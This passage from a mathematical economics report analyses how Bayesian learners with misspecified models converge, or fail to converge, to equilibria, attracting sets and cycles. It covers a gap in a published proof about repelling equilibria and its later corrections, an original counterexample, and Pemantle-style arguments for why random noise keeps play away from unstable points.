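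If A is attracting but not globally attracting, the path must also enter A's basin. It can't be too close to the edge, because the solution it tracks might then start outside the basin. Faure and Roth (2009), in *Stochastic approximations of set-valued dynamical systems*, therefore take a compact region K inside the basin. They show that there are a length T and an error limit α, both depending on K, such that a path converges to A if it starts in K and, on every stretch of length T, stays within α of some solution.

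A learning process often has several attracting sets. Suppose there are finitely many, and every action frequency is either an equilibrium or in the basin of one of these sets. Esponda and colleagues prove that the action frequency then approaches either one of the attracting sets or the set of equilibria. Under payoffs B, the frequency must therefore converge to one of the three equilibria, but the result does not determine which.

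### Two actions that undermine themselves

Under payoffs A, the more often the learner takes an action, the less appealing that action becomes. A share of x1 above 1/2 falls like σ(0)e^(−s) until it reaches 1/2, and a share of x2 above 1/2 does the same. Even from constant play of one action, this takes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of slow time, during which the number of periods doubles. A solution that reaches 1/2 stays there, because the motion on either side is back toward 1/2. The time limit ln 2 therefore works for every starting point and every ε, so the even split is globally attracting. The frequency converges to it with probability one from any full-support prior, meaning one that gives every region of models positive probability.

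With a uniform prior, one can confirm this without the differential inclusion. Let D be the number of 1s so far minus the number of 0s. The learner's average θ is below 1/2 exactly when D is negative, and the learner then takes x1, which produces a 1 with probability 3/4. When D is positive, the learner takes x2, which produces a 0 with probability 3/4. So whenever D is nonzero, it moves one step toward zero with probability 3/4 and one step away with probability 1/4.

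D is therefore a random walk with a steady pull back to zero. In the long run, it equals zero in a third of periods and is one step away in four ninths of them, and its average distance from zero is exactly 1. Because D keeps crossing zero, the learner keeps taking both actions and never settles on one.

But the frequency does settle. D stays small while t grows, so D/t tends to zero and the share of 1s tends to 1/2. That share also depends on the actions taken, and by the law of large numbers it must equal 1/4 + σ_t(x1)/2 in the long run. Therefore σ_t(x1) must tend to 1/2.

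This result doesn't depend on how the learner breaks ties. If the learner always takes x1 when D = 0, D is positive in half of all periods, zero in a third and negative in a sixth. The learner takes x2 when D is positive and x1 otherwise, so it takes each action half the time. The share of x1 fluctuates more than the share of 1s among the outcomes. After t periods, the share of 1s is typically within a few multiples of 1/t of one half, while the share of x1 has a standard deviation of about 0.87/√t, which is nearly one percentage point after 10,000 periods.

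### Nyarko's monopolist

The monopolist also comes to prefer the other price after charging either one, but its two prices are far from symmetric. As before, average sales are 34 at a price of 2 and 2 at a price of 10, and the firm models average sales as a line, α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. Esponda and Pouzo assume that the firm expects sales to vary around the line with normally distributed errors of variance one.

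With normal errors, finding the closest model amounts to minimising the average squared error in predicted sales. Let σ be the share of periods in which the firm charges 10. Apart from terms that do not involve the model, the divergence is

K(α, β, σ) = ½(1 − σ)(34 − α + 2β)² + ½σ(2 − α + 10β)².

Expected revenue is price times predicted sales, so under a model (α, β) the high price brings in

10(α − 10β) − 2(α − 2β) = 8(α − 12β)

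more than the low price. The firm therefore charges 10 if α exceeds 12β and 2 if α is below 12β.

If the firm hardly ever charges 10, the best fit has α at its upper limit of 40. Setting the derivative of K with respect to β to zero then gives

(1 − σ)(2β − 6) + 5σ(10β − 38) = 0, so β = (3 + 92σ)/(1 + 24σ).

This β rises with σ because each sale at the high price disappoints the firm and leads it to believe that demand falls more steeply with price. At σ = 1/16, β reaches its upper limit of 3.5, and for larger σ only α can adjust.

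| Share σ of price 10 | Closest model | α − 12β | Price the firm prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/36 | α = 40, β from 3 to 10/3 | from 4 down to 0 | 10 |
| 1/36 to 1/16 | α = 40, β from 10/3 to 3.5 | from 0 down to −2 | 2 |
| 1/16 to 1/4 | α = 40, β = 3.5 | −2 | 2 |
| 1/4 to 1 | α = 41 − 4σ, β = 3.5 | −1 − 4σ | 2 |

At σ = 1 many models fit equally well. They all satisfy α − 10β = 2 with β at least 3, so α − 12β = 2 − 2β is negative. This confirms that there is no pure equilibrium and that the firm is indifferent only at σ = 1/36.

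The inclusion is now one-dimensional. Below 1/36 the firm charges 10 and the share σ rises at speed 1 − σ. Above 1/36 it charges 2 and the share falls at speed σ. The share takes ln(36/35) ≈ 0.03 units of slow time to reach 1/36 from 0, and ln 36 ≈ 3.58 units from 1. Every starting point therefore reaches 1/36 within ln 36 units, so 1/36 is globally attracting. Nyarko had shown that the firm's price never settles. By the chaining argument, the share of periods at each price nevertheless converges. Esponda and Pouzo had earlier proved a similar result for a firm that learns only one demand parameter and faces random shocks to its payoffs.

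Convergence can be very slow in calendar time. Suppose the firm charges 10 in its first t periods. Apart from noise and the influence of the prior, it then charges 2 until the share of price 10 has fallen to 1/36, which happens in period 36t. If the firm sets prices weekly and starts with 100 weeks at the high price, the share reaches 1/36 only in week 3,600, after about 69 years. The opposite imbalance disappears quickly. After 3,500 weeks at the low price, 100 weeks at the high price are enough to correct it. The equilibrium is globally attracting in both cases, but after a long run at the high price it would be a poor forecast for the next few decades.

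### An attracting cycle

An attracting set need not contain an equilibrium. Esponda and colleagues describe a learner with three actions, x1, x2 and x3, whose outcome is a list of three numbers (y1, y2, y3), each with normal noise. The mean of the list is (1, 0, 0) after x1, (0, 1, 0) after x2 and (0, 0, 1) after x3. The learner believes its actions don't affect the outcome, and its models are lists of nonnegative means (θ1, θ2, θ3) that sum to 1. The closest model is the average of the data, so θ(σ) = σ.

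A learner who is certain of the model (1, 0, 0) takes x2, one who is certain of (0, 1, 0) takes x3, and one who is certain of (0, 0, 1) takes x1. Esponda and colleagues specify the policy at other beliefs with a diagram. The following payoffs produce a policy with the same pattern and make it possible to calculate the cycle:

| Action | Payoff | Expected payoff at frequency σ |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | y3 − 2y2 | σ(x3) − 2σ(x2) |
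| x2 | y1 − 2y3 | σ(x1) − 2σ(x3) |
| x3 | y2 − 2y1 | σ(x2) − 2σ(x1) |

The only equilibrium is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), where the learner expects −1/3 from every action. To see how the frequency moves elsewhere, let V be the expected payoff of the best action at the current frequency. Suppose x1 is best. If the learner keeps taking x1, the shares of x2 and x3 both shrink like e^(−s), and so does σ(x3) − 2σ(x2). The same holds for the other actions, so on every solution that starts away from the centre

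V(s) = V(0) e^(−s).

V therefore tends to zero. It is lowest at the centre, where it equals −1/3, and it is zero exactly on a triangle around the centre with corners

(4/7, 1/7, 2/7), (2/7, 4/7, 1/7) and (1/7, 2/7, 4/7).

Solutions that start inside the triangle move out towards it, and those that start outside move in. Since |V| never exceeds 1, a single time bound works for all of these solutions. The triangle is therefore attracting, and its basin contains every frequency except the centre.

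On the triangle itself, the frequency never stops moving. From (4/7, 1/7, 2/7), the learner takes x2 until the frequency reaches (2/7, 4/7, 1/7), then x3 until it reaches (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), then x1 until it returns to the start. Each side takes ln 2 units of slow time, so each run of a single action lasts as long as the whole history before it.

Every frequency other than the centre is in the triangle's basin, so the actual frequency must either follow this cycle or converge to the centre. Because the centre is unstable, Esponda and colleagues conclude that the learner follows the cycle with probability one. A full round multiplies the number of elapsed periods by eight, so the learner completes little more than three rounds between period 1,000 and period 1,000,000. Someone who watched it for a few hundred periods in the middle of a run could easily conclude that it had settled on one action.

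### Robust attraction and the role of the prior

When no set smaller than the whole space is globally attracting, where play ends up may depend on the prior and on luck. Esponda and colleagues prove that an attracting set is a possible outcome if it passes an additional test. They enlarge the learner's choices slightly, so that at frequency σ it may take any action that some frequency σ̃ within ε of σ would allow:

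σ̇ ∈ ⋃_{‖σ̃ − σ‖ < ε} ΔF(ΔΘ(σ̃)) − σ.

An attracting set A is robustly attracting if, for some ε > 0, every solution of this perturbed inclusion that starts close enough to A stays in A's basin. The definition uses the perturbed inclusion because, at any finite date, the learner's belief matches the closest models only approximately.

Strict equilibria are always robustly attracting. Near a strict equilibrium with action x, the learner chooses only x at every frequency within some distance r of the equilibrium. If ε is below r/2 and the frequency starts within r/2 of the equilibrium, x is the only choice even in the perturbed inclusion. Each play of x brings the frequency closer to the equilibrium, so it stays within r/2. The same reasoning applies to any set with a neighbourhood in which every available action reduces the distance to the set. Esponda and colleagues add that attracting sets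 are always robustly attracting if there are only two actions, or if the models form an interval and a unique one fits best at each frequency.

They also give an example of an attracting equilibrium that fails the test. Solutions spiral in towards it, and staircases with ever smaller steps lead from each turn of the spiral to the turn outside it. Esponda and colleagues argue that only perturbed solutions, not ordinary ones, can get onto a staircase from the spiral. This seems doubtful, because the steps shrink towards a point on the spiral, where upper hemicontinuity makes the same actions available, and they shrink so fast that a solution could climb infinitely many of them in a finite time. More generally, perturbed solutions come arbitrarily close to ordinary ones over any fixed time interval as ε shrinks, so by the chaining argument every compact attracting set seems to be robustly attracting.

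For each robustly attracting set A, Esponda and colleagues prove that there is a full-support prior from which the action frequency converges to A with positive probability. They construct this prior by starting with a learner that has any full-support prior and giving it a long imaginary history in which the action frequency was close to A and the outcomes were close to their averages. The learner's belief after this history still gives weight to every region of models, so it can serve as the full-support prior of a new learner. The new learner makes the same choices that the first would have made after the imaginary history. With positive probability, the outcomes it sees also stay close to their averages. The frequency then returns to the basin whenever it leaves, and the chaining argument shows that it converges to A. The first learner need not have been able to produce the imaginary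 history, because the proof uses only the resulting belief.

For example, suppose that under payoffs B the learner's initial belief is a uniform prior updated on thirty 1s and ten 0s. The learner starts with x1 and abandons it only if the 0s it then observes outnumber the 1s by more than 20. As long as it takes x1, each outcome is a 1 with probability 3/4, so the chance that the 0s ever lead by 20 is (1/3)^20, or less than one in three billion. If the initial belief instead reflects ten 1s and thirty 0s, the learner is just as likely to stay with x2.

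The theorem therefore shows that for each robustly attracting set, some prior leads to it, but not what happens from a prior chosen in advance. Faure and Roth give a result for a given process. They call a point attainable if, after any date, however late, the process has a positive probability of coming arbitrarily close to that point. If the basin of an attractor contains an attainable point, the process converges to that attractor with positive probability.

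But their theorem requires that, after any history, the probability of a large tracking error is below a bound that depends only on the date. A Bayesian learner does not satisfy this condition. Under payoffs A, a long run of x1 in which every outcome happens to be 0 convinces the learner that θ is close to 0. The learner goes on taking x1, although the closest model at that frequency is 3/4 and every solution moves towards x2. Such a run is extremely unlikely but possible at every date, and after it a large tracking error is almost certain. Esponda and colleagues report a similar obstacle to using Benaïm's earlier theorem for ordinary differential equations, so they developed their own argument.

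For a given prior, these results on attraction do not establish whether the probability of reaching a particular set is positive, or how large it is. That probability can depend on details that the differential inclusion leaves out, such as how the learner breaks ties. Under payoffs B with a uniform prior, the random walk D gives the exact probability of ending up with x1, which is 3/4 if the learner breaks ties in favour of x1 and 1/4 if it breaks them in favour of x2.

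## What makes an equilibrium repelling, and does that alone rule it out?

Nearby solutions move away from the even split under payoffs B and from the centre of the three-action cycle, but the results on attraction do not rule out convergence to either point. To exclude such points, Esponda and colleagues defined a class of repelling equilibria in their October 2019 preprint and stated a theorem that the action frequency converges to any given one of them with probability zero.

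### The definition

An equilibrium σ* is repelling if it has an open neighbourhood U, and there is a time T, with the following property. For every frequency σ in U, every action x in F(ΔΘ(σ*)) and every number β̄ below 1, there is a β between β̄ and 1 such that every solution starting from

βσ + (1 − β) 1(x)

is outside U at some time between 0 and T.

The displayed point is σ pushed slightly towards action x. After t periods, one more play of x moves the frequency from σ to the point with β = t/(t+1), so a β close to 1 means one more play after a long history. The definition covers pushes towards every action in F(ΔΘ(σ*)), because near σ* the learner might take any of them. It also covers pushes from every σ in U, because the frequency will rarely equal σ* exactly.

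For each β̄ < 1, however close to 1, some push with β > β̄ has to work, but not every small push does. Under payoffs B, for example, suppose the share of x1 is 0.49 and the push is towards x1. If β = 0.50/0.51 ≈ 0.980, the push lands on 1/2, where a solution can stay for ever. Any smaller push lands below 1/2, and from there the share of x1 can only fall.

Every solution must leave, which matters at ties because several solutions may start from the same point there. A solution only has to leave once and may come back later. The frequency should therefore not settle at a repelling equilibrium, though it might pass nearby repeatedly.

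The even split meets this definition under payoffs B. Let U be the shares of x1 between 1/4 and 3/4, and let T = 1. If the share of x1 starts above 1/2, the share of x2 shrinks like e^(−s) and falls below 1/4 within ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of slow time. If the share of x1 starts below 1/2, it shrinks in the same way. A solution can stay only if it starts at exactly 1/2, and for any σ and x at most one β leads to that start. A single T works because the speed jumps at 1/2, so a solution that starts arbitrarily close to the even split still moves away immediately at a speed of almost 1/2.

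### The centre of the cycle, with and without a duplicate action

The centre of the three-action cycle is repelling for a similar reason. With the payoffs given earlier, the best action's expected payoff V is −1/3 at the centre and higher everywhere else, and V(s) = V(0)e^(−s) along every solution that doesn't start at the centre. Let U be the region where V is below −1/6. If such a solution starts in U, V(0) is at least −1/3, so V rises to −1/6 and the solution leaves U within ln 2 units of s.

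In this case, every nearby point other than the centre itself is a starting point from which all solutions leave. A simpler definition could have asked for just that. Esponda and colleagues explain why they did not with a fourth action, x3′, which has the same effect on outcomes as x3 and which the learner may take whenever it may take x3. There is now a whole line of equilibria:

σ(x1) = σ(x2) = σ(x3) + σ(x3′) = 1/3.

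Every neighbourhood of one of these equilibria contains others, and a solution that starts at any of them can stay there. The simpler definition would therefore count none of them as repelling, although adding a duplicate action should not make the learner's behaviour more stable.

Under the actual definition, they are all repelling. From a point on the line, one more play of any action raises one of the three totals above 1/3 and takes the frequency off the line. From a point off the line, at most one size of push towards a given action lands on the line, so there is always some smaller push that misses it, after which V grows as before.

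### Repelling is stronger than not attracting

An equilibrium is not attracting if even a few nearby solutions stay away from it, but it is repelling only if all solutions leave after suitable pushes. Many equilibria are neither attracting nor repelling. For example, duplicating x1 under payoffs A creates a line of equilibria where x1 and its duplicate have a combined share of 1/2. No equilibrium on this line is attracting on its own, because a solution can rest at a neighbouring one. They aren't repelling either, because a solution that starts nearby can return to the line and stay there.

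Pure equilibria are never repelling. If the learner has always taken x, playing x again doesn't change the frequency, so a solution can stay there. This is true even of a pure equilibrium that play has no chance of reaching. For example, suppose that in the two-action example x1 yields 1 when the outcome is 1, while x2 always yields 3/4. The learner prefers x1 if its average θ is above 3/4 and x2 if it is below. Always playing x1 leads to the model 3/4, where the learner is indifferent, so always playing x1 is an equilibrium. But at every other frequency the learner prefers x2, and the share of x1 falls.

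With a uniform prior, this learner eventually takes x2 forever. While it takes x1, the number of 1s minus three quarters of the number of periods is a random walk without drift, so the average θ eventually falls below 3/4. The learner then takes x2, which produces a 1 only a quarter of the time, and the average has a fixed positive chance of never recovering. If it does recover, the learner returns to x1 and the average eventually falls below 3/4 again. Play therefore converges to x1 with probability zero, but the theorem about repelling equilibria does not cover this case.

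### The argument for probability zero

The proof in the 2019 preprint starts from a history in which the results on beliefs and tracking both hold, which happens with probability one. Let σ* be a repelling equilibrium, and choose ε so small that every frequency within 2ε of σ* lies in U. Suppose the actual frequency σ_t is within ε of σ* at some late period t.

By then the learner's belief puts almost all its weight on models that fit almost as well as the closest ones. Since F is upper hemicontinuous, the next action x must belong to F(ΔΘ(σ*)). During the next period, the continuous path w moves in a straight line from σ_t towards 1(x), through every point βσ_t + (1 − β)1(x) with β between 1 and t/(t+1). Setting β̄ = t/(t+1) in the definition gives a point on this line from which every solution leaves U within T units of slow time.

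By the tracking theorem, w stays within ε of a solution that starts at that point for the T units of time after w passes through it. At some moment during that time, the solution is outside U and therefore at least 2ε from σ*, so w is more than ε from σ*. The frequency therefore can't stay within ε of σ*, and can't converge to it.

The line that w covers in one period gets shorter as t grows, so the definition has to require that a suitable push exist within any distance, however small. The time T has to be the same for all pushes because tracking works only over a fixed horizon.

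If the proof were correct, it would rule out the whole line of equilibria in the four-action example, which is more than the theorem provides. A line contains uncountably many points, and uncountably many events of probability zero can together have positive probability. But the proof fixes a history before choosing an equilibrium, so for that history it would rule out every equilibrium on the line.

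### Where the tracking solution starts

The last step of the proof needs a solution that starts exactly where w is. A solution that only starts nearby might start at σ* and stay there forever, and then w could stay there too. The preprint states the tracking theorem with an exact start, but its appendix proves it only for a nearby start.

The speed of w is bounded, so some sequence of stretches of w that start at later and later dates converges to a limiting path. The appendix shows that this path solves the differential inclusion, so late stretches of w are close to a solution. But that solution starts at the limit of the stretches' starting points, which may differ slightly from where any one of them starts.

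Payoffs B show how much this slight difference can matter. Consider the path

w(τ) = 1/2 + e^(−τ),

where w is the share of x1. It stays above 1/2, where the inclusion requires the share to rise, and yet it falls towards 1/2 at speed e^(−τ). It still satisfies the inclusion up to an error that vanishes. At a distance of only e^(−τ) lies the even split, where every speed from −1/2 to 1/2 is possible, and this range includes −e^(−τ) once τ is at least ln 2. The tracking argument has to tolerate errors of this kind, because a learner's belief never matches the closest model exactly.

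There is a solution close to this path, namely the one that stays at 1/2. Its distance from w is e^(−τ), which tends to zero. A solution that starts exactly on the path behaves quite differently. If it starts at time τ, then after ln 2 more units it has reached

1 − ½(1/2 − e^(−τ)) = 3/4 + ½e^(−τ),

whereas the path has come down to 1/2 + ½e^(−τ). The gap is exactly 1/4, however late the solution starts. The exact-start version of the tracking theorem is therefore false for this path, although the nearby-start version is true.

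The path is easy to produce as a sequence of actions. On the slow clock, e^(−τ) is about 0.56/t after t periods, so on this path the number of x1 plays exceeds t/2 by a nearly constant amount. For example, suppose a learner takes x1 twice and then alternates between x2 and x1. Its count of x1 is always between half a play and one play ahead of t/2, so its frequency approaches 1/2 from above without reaching it. A payoff-maximising learner under payoffs B is extremely unlikely to produce this sequence for long, but proving that requires considering the outcomes as well as the inclusion.

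For an ordinary differential equation whose speed varies smoothly, a small change in the starting point makes little difference over a fixed time. If the speeds at two points differ by at most L times the distance between them, solutions that start δ apart are at most δe^(LT) apart after T units of time. A solution that starts near w(τ) can then be replaced by one that starts exactly there. Under payoffs B no such L exists, because the speeds just below and just above 1/2 differ by almost 1. The speed also jumps under payoffs A, but solutions from the two sides move towards each other, so a small error at the start stays small.

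Restricting the theorem to smooth equations does not save it, because a smooth equation has no repelling equilibria in the sense of the definition. By the same bound, a solution that starts close enough to an equilibrium takes longer than any given T to leave its neighbourhood, so no single T works for all small pushes. The definition requires a speed that changes abruptly, and such a change can also make the exact start fail.

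### The corrections

The mistake goes back to the mathematics the preprint relied on. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin's 2005 paper defined tracking with an exact start and stated that this was equivalent to a simpler condition on the limits of late stretches. They withdrew the claim for differential inclusions in *A Note on Asymptotic Pseudo Trajectories for Set-Valued Dynamics* (2022), after Scholom Schechtman pointed out the error. The equivalence does hold for locally Lipschitz equations, the smooth case just described. Their corrected definition lets the solution start anywhere, which they note is strictly weaker for inclusions than requiring an exact start.

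In their January 2026 chapter, which allows the process to start near the equilibrium, Esponda and Pouzo say that the tracking theorem alone cannot rule out convergence to an unstable equilibrium. They refer readers to other work that uses noise to rule it out. The *Journal of Economic Theory* published the earlier article by Esponda and colleagues in 2021 and a correction in 2022 (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, *Corrigendum to "Asymptotic behavior of Bayesian learners with misspecified models"*).

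The results on attraction still hold after this change, because it doesn't matter which solution in the basin the frequency follows, as long as the frequency is not too close to the basin's edge. Play also still cannot converge to a frequency that is not an equilibrium, since no solution can stay at such a point.

Tracking alone cannot rule out an equilibrium. Esponda and colleagues mention a general property of the set of points that a tracked path keeps returning to, which Benaïm and his co-authors call internal chain transitivity. Roughly, one can get from any point in the set to any other by following solutions within the set for long stretches and making arbitrarily small jumps between them. Every equilibrium, stable or not, has this property as a one-point set, because the solution that stays there leads from the point back to itself.

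The argument that the learner in the three-action example follows the cycle with probability one relied on the theorem about repelling equilibria, so that conclusion needs another proof. The preprint's claim that a learner with one unknown parameter never ends up at a mixed equilibrium with a repelling model also needs another proof.

### A policy that settles at a repelling equilibrium

Although the proof has a gap, the theorem's conclusion is correct under payoffs B with a uniform prior. As before, let D be the number of 1s minus the number of 0s. The learner takes x1 when D is positive and x2 when D is negative, and in both cases D moves away from zero with probability 3/4. Each time D leaves zero, it returns with probability 1/3, so the expected number of returns over the infinite history is 1/2. After D's last visit to zero, the learner takes the same action for ever.

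But the preprint states its theorem for every upper hemicontinuous policy correspondence, whether or not the learner maximises anything. The theorem is false at that level of generality. The following counterexample is original to this report.

This example has the same outcome probabilities as the two-action example. The models are the values of θ between 0.01 and 0.99, with a uniform prior. The learner's belief has mean m and variance v. The learner takes the action it would take under payoffs B, unless m is within v^(1/4) of 1/2, in which case it takes the other action.

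| Mean of the belief | Action |
|---|---|
| Above 1/2 by more than v^(1/4) | x1 |
| Above 1/2 by less than v^(1/4) | x2 |
| Below 1/2 by less than v^(1/4) | x1 |
| Below 1/2 by more than v^(1/4) | x2 |

On the boundaries between these cases, including m = 1/2, the learner may take either action.

The correspondence is upper hemicontinuous. The mean and variance change continuously with the belief, so if a belief falls strictly inside one of the four cases, all sufficiently close beliefs fall in the same case and lead to the same action. At every other belief, the correspondence allows both actions, so upper hemicontinuity holds there too. The restricted interval of models also satisfies the preprint's assumption about log-likelihood ratios.

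The differential inclusion is the same as under payoffs B. At every frequency a single model fits best, so the inclusion depends only on what the learner does when it is certain of a model. Such a belief has zero variance, and at zero variance the range in which the learner reverses its choice disappears. The learner takes x1 if it is certain of a θ above 1/2, x2 if it is certain of a θ below 1/2, and either action if it is certain of 1/2. The even split is therefore still repelling, with the same U and T.

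But a learner with finitely many observations is never certain. After t periods, a belief centred near 1/2 has a variance of about 1/(4t), so the learner reverses its choice when m is within about 0.71/t^(1/4) of 1/2. After 10,000 periods, this distance is 0.07, while the standard deviation of the belief is 0.005.

The prior is symmetric around 1/2, so m is above 1/2 exactly when D is positive. Inside the reversal range, the learner takes x2 when D is positive and x1 when it is negative, as under payoffs A, so D moves towards zero with probability 3/4. In the long run, D is about 1 away from zero on average. After 10,000 periods, a distance of 1 puts m only 0.00005 away from 1/2, and D would have to be about 1,400 away from zero for m to leave the reversal range.

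If the learner leaves the range, it most likely does so at the beginning. It leaves if its first six outcomes are all the same, because m is then about 0.37 from 1/2 and v^(1/4) is about 0.33. Whatever the first outcome is, each of the next five repeats it with probability 1/4, so this happens with probability (1/4)^5, or 1 in 1,024. All other ways of leaving the range for the first time have a combined probability of about 1 in 10,000. This total is small because the limit on |D| grows roughly like 1.4t^(3/4), while the chance that D is k steps from zero falls by a factor of about three with each extra step.

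The learner stays in the reversal range forever with a probability of about 99.9 per cent. When it does, |D| remains below a multiple of t^(3/4), so D/t tends to zero and the share of 1s tends to 1/2. By the law of large numbers, the difference between that share and 1/4 + σ_t(x1)/2 also tends to zero, so σ_t(x1) tends to 1/2, which is a repelling equilibrium.

The example also contradicts the exact-start version of the tracking theorem. The learner's frequency keeps taking values slightly different from 1/2, and every solution that starts at one of these values moves away from 1/2, yet the frequency stays close to 1/2. Upper hemicontinuity does not prevent this. It requires both actions to be available to a learner who is certain that θ = 1/2, but once they are, it does not restrict what the learner does at nearby beliefs.

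A myopic payoff maximiser would not use this policy. In the two-action example, the payoff depends on an outcome that is either 0 or 1, so the expected payoff of each action depends only on the mean of the belief. Two learners with a mean of 0.51 must therefore rank the actions the same way, even if one is much more certain than the other, but the constructed policy makes them choose differently. A patient payoff maximiser would not use it either, because patience makes no difference in this example. The counterexample therefore does not rule out a theorem about learners who maximise their payoffs, but the proof of such a theorem has to use the link between their actual beliefs and their actions, as well as the randomness of the outcomes that move those beliefs.

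## How does randomness keep play away from an unstable equilibrium?

Under the differential inclusion, play can always stay at an equilibrium, so a proof that play avoids an unstable equilibrium must use the random outcomes that change the learner's belief. The calculation is short and exact for payoffs B with a uniform prior.

### A walk that runs away from zero

The previous section used the fact that D, the excess of 1s over 0s, returns to zero from 1 with probability 1/3. To derive this, let r be the probability of a return. The next step takes D to zero with probability 1/4. Otherwise it takes D to 2, from where D has to come down by one step twice. Hence

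r = 1/4 + (3/4) r²,

which has the solutions 1/3 and 1. D gains half a step per period on average while it is positive, so it has some chance of never returning. This rules out 1 and leaves r = 1/3. By symmetry, the chance is the same from −1. From a distance of k steps it is (1/3)^k, or 1 in 243 from five steps away.

D therefore returns to zero exactly k times with probability (2/3)(1/3)^k. These probabilities add up to one, so the number of returns is finite, the action settles, and the even split has probability zero. In Berk's coin example, by contrast, the log odds have no drift and, as Esponda and Pouzo note, return to zero infinitely often.

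The rule for breaking ties affects which action wins. A learner that always takes x1 at ties ends up with x1 with probability 3/4, as noted earlier, because D leaves zero upwards with that probability and each departure is the last with probability 2/3, whichever way D goes. Suppose instead that the learner alternates at ties, starting with x1. The last departure is then one at which it took x1 with probability (2/3)(1 + 1/9 + 1/81 + …) = 3/4, and x1 wins with probability

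(3/4)(3/4) + (1/4)(1/4) = 5/8.

No tie rule can make the even split a possible limit, since D changes by one in every period and cannot rest at zero.

### A smooth version of the same instability

Under payoffs B the direction of motion changes abruptly at the even split. Most of the mathematics on unstable equilibria assumes a smooth change, which small random shocks to payoffs can provide. Suppose that each period adds a bonus to the payoff from x1, drawn evenly from the range −s to s, and that the learner sees the bonus before it chooses. If its average θ is m, it expects x1 to pay 2m − 1 more than x2 before the bonus. Near m = 1/2 it therefore takes x1 with probability 1/2 + (2m − 1)/(2s), and the next outcome is a 1 with probability

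f(m) = 1/2 + (m − 1/2)/(2s).

On the slow clock, m moves at an average speed of f(m) − m = λ(m − 1/2), where λ = 1/(2s) − 1. If s is below 1/2, λ is positive and m tends to move away from 1/2. Larger bonuses, with s above 1/2, make λ negative. The even split at m = 1/2 then becomes attracting because the learner's belief has too little influence on its choices.

Let z_n be the distance of m from 1/2, with its sign. Apart from a small shift in the count of periods, it follows

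z_{n+1} = (1 + λ/n) z_n + ξ_{n+1}/n,

where ξ is the random part of the outcome. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each ξ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. Without the noise, a process that started at zero would stay there for ever.

Take λ = 1, which corresponds to s = 1/4. Dividing both sides by n + 1 gives

z_{n+1}/(n+1) = z_n/n + ξ_{n+1}/(n(n+1)),

so z_n/n tends to the random sum

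W = z_1 + ξ_2/2 + ξ_3/6 + ξ_4/12 + …

For any other positive λ, the same method works with the product (1 + λ)(1 + λ/2)…(1 + λ/(n−1)) in place of n. This product grows like a constant times n^λ, and the sum still converges because its terms shrink like 1/k^(1+λ). In every case z_n is close to a constant times W n^λ for large n, so it can tend to zero only if W is zero.

The probability that W takes any particular value is zero. Suppose W took some value w with probability p. Reversing the sign of a single ξ_k does not change the probability of a history, but it moves W up or down from w by twice the coefficient of ξ_k. The coefficients all differ, so reversing different signs leads to different values of W. This would give infinitely many disjoint events, each with probability p, and their total probability would exceed 1 unless p = 0.

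With λ = 1 and z_1 = 0, the first shock determines the direction, because it contributes 1/2 or −1/2 and all later shocks together can contribute at most 1/2.

The calculation also shows that an unstable equilibrium can appear to hold for a long time. For z_n to grow tenfold, the number of elapsed periods has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/λ). This factor is 10 if λ = 1 but ten billion if λ = 0.1, which corresponds to bonuses of up to about 0.45. The probability of converging to the even split is zero in both cases, but with λ = 0.1 play may stay close to it for longer than anyone could observe.

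### Pemantle's theorem

In 1990 Robin Pemantle proved a general result for processes with any number of dimensions and a drift that need not be linear. They have the form

v_{n+1} = v_n + a_n (F(v_n) + ξ_{n+1}),

where a_n is the step size and ξ has mean zero given the past. A point p with F(p) = 0 is linearly unstable, in the terminology of *Phase transitions in non-linear urns with interacting types* (2020), if the matrix of derivatives of F at p has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. Some small displacement from p then grows exponentially on the slow clock, as z did.

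In more than one dimension, some solutions may still converge to an unstable point p. Similarly, a marble placed at the front of a saddle can roll down to the middle, although the slightest sideways push makes it roll off. The starting points from which solutions converge to p form the stable set of p. The noise has to move the process off this whole set, because moving it from p to another point in the set would only delay its convergence to p.

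Pemantle's theorem gives convergence to p probability zero if F has continuous second derivatives and the following conditions hold near p.

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| p is linearly unstable | Drift carries the process further away once it is off the stable set |
| a_n is between c₁/n^γ and c₂/n^γ, with γ above 1/2 and at most 1 | Steps are large enough in total to leave p, but small enough for the noise to average out |
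| In every direction, the positive part of the noise averages at least some c₃ > 0 | Noise can move the process off the stable set, wherever that set lies |
| The noise never exceeds a fixed bound | No single shock can undo a long movement away from p |

The proof is easiest to follow in one dimension with a_n = 1/n. Suppose the noise near p has variance at least K, and let z be the distance from p after n periods. The squared distance one period later averages at least z² + K/n², because the drift does not point towards p and the shock adds variance. Over all later periods, these additions sum to about K/n. If c is small enough, the process therefore has a probability above 1/2 of getting at least c/√n away from p, whatever its history.

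Once it is that far away, only the shocks can bring it back, and their combined variance over all later periods is at most some C/n. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that they never bring it back to within c/(2√n) of p is at least

a = c²/(c² + 4C).

This number does not depend on n, so after every history the process has a probability above a/2 of not converging to p. But if convergence had positive probability, its conditional probability would exceed 1 − a/2 after some histories. This is a contradiction, so convergence has probability zero. In more than one dimension, Pemantle replaces the distance from p with a measure of distance from the stable set.

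Michel Benaïm's 1999 lecture notes, *Dynamics of Stochastic Approximation Algorithms*, extended the theorem to unstable cycles but still assumed bounded noise. *Generalized Urn Models of Evolutionary Processes* applies this kind of result to populations of several types. It rules out convergence to linearly unstable equilibria and cycles at which every type keeps a positive share.

### Learners who see the same signal

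These theorems do not cover a common case in economics, where several players learn from one public signal. Murooka and Yamamoto (2023), in *Higher-Order Misspecification and Equilibrium Stability*, give three reasons. All players see the same random shock, so the noise in their beliefs is perfectly correlated. The shock is normally distributed, so it has no upper bound. And the drift at a finite date differs slightly from its long-run limit F, because the players' actions depend on how uncertain they still are.

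Murooka and Yamamoto (2025), in *Bayesian Learning When Players Are Misspecified about Others*, prove a theorem that allows all three. It keeps the form of Pemantle's processes, with a step size of 1/(t+1) in period t. A drift F̃ that may change from period to period takes the place of F, and the noise is bε. Here ε is a single standard normal shock, drawn afresh in each period, and the vector b gives its effect on each variable. Let p be linearly unstable under F, and let H be the flat space through p that approximates its stable set. The process converges to p with probability zero if, near p and after some date,

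- |b · h| is at least some κ > 0 for every unit vector h perpendicular to H, and
- F̃ differs from F by at most K/t.

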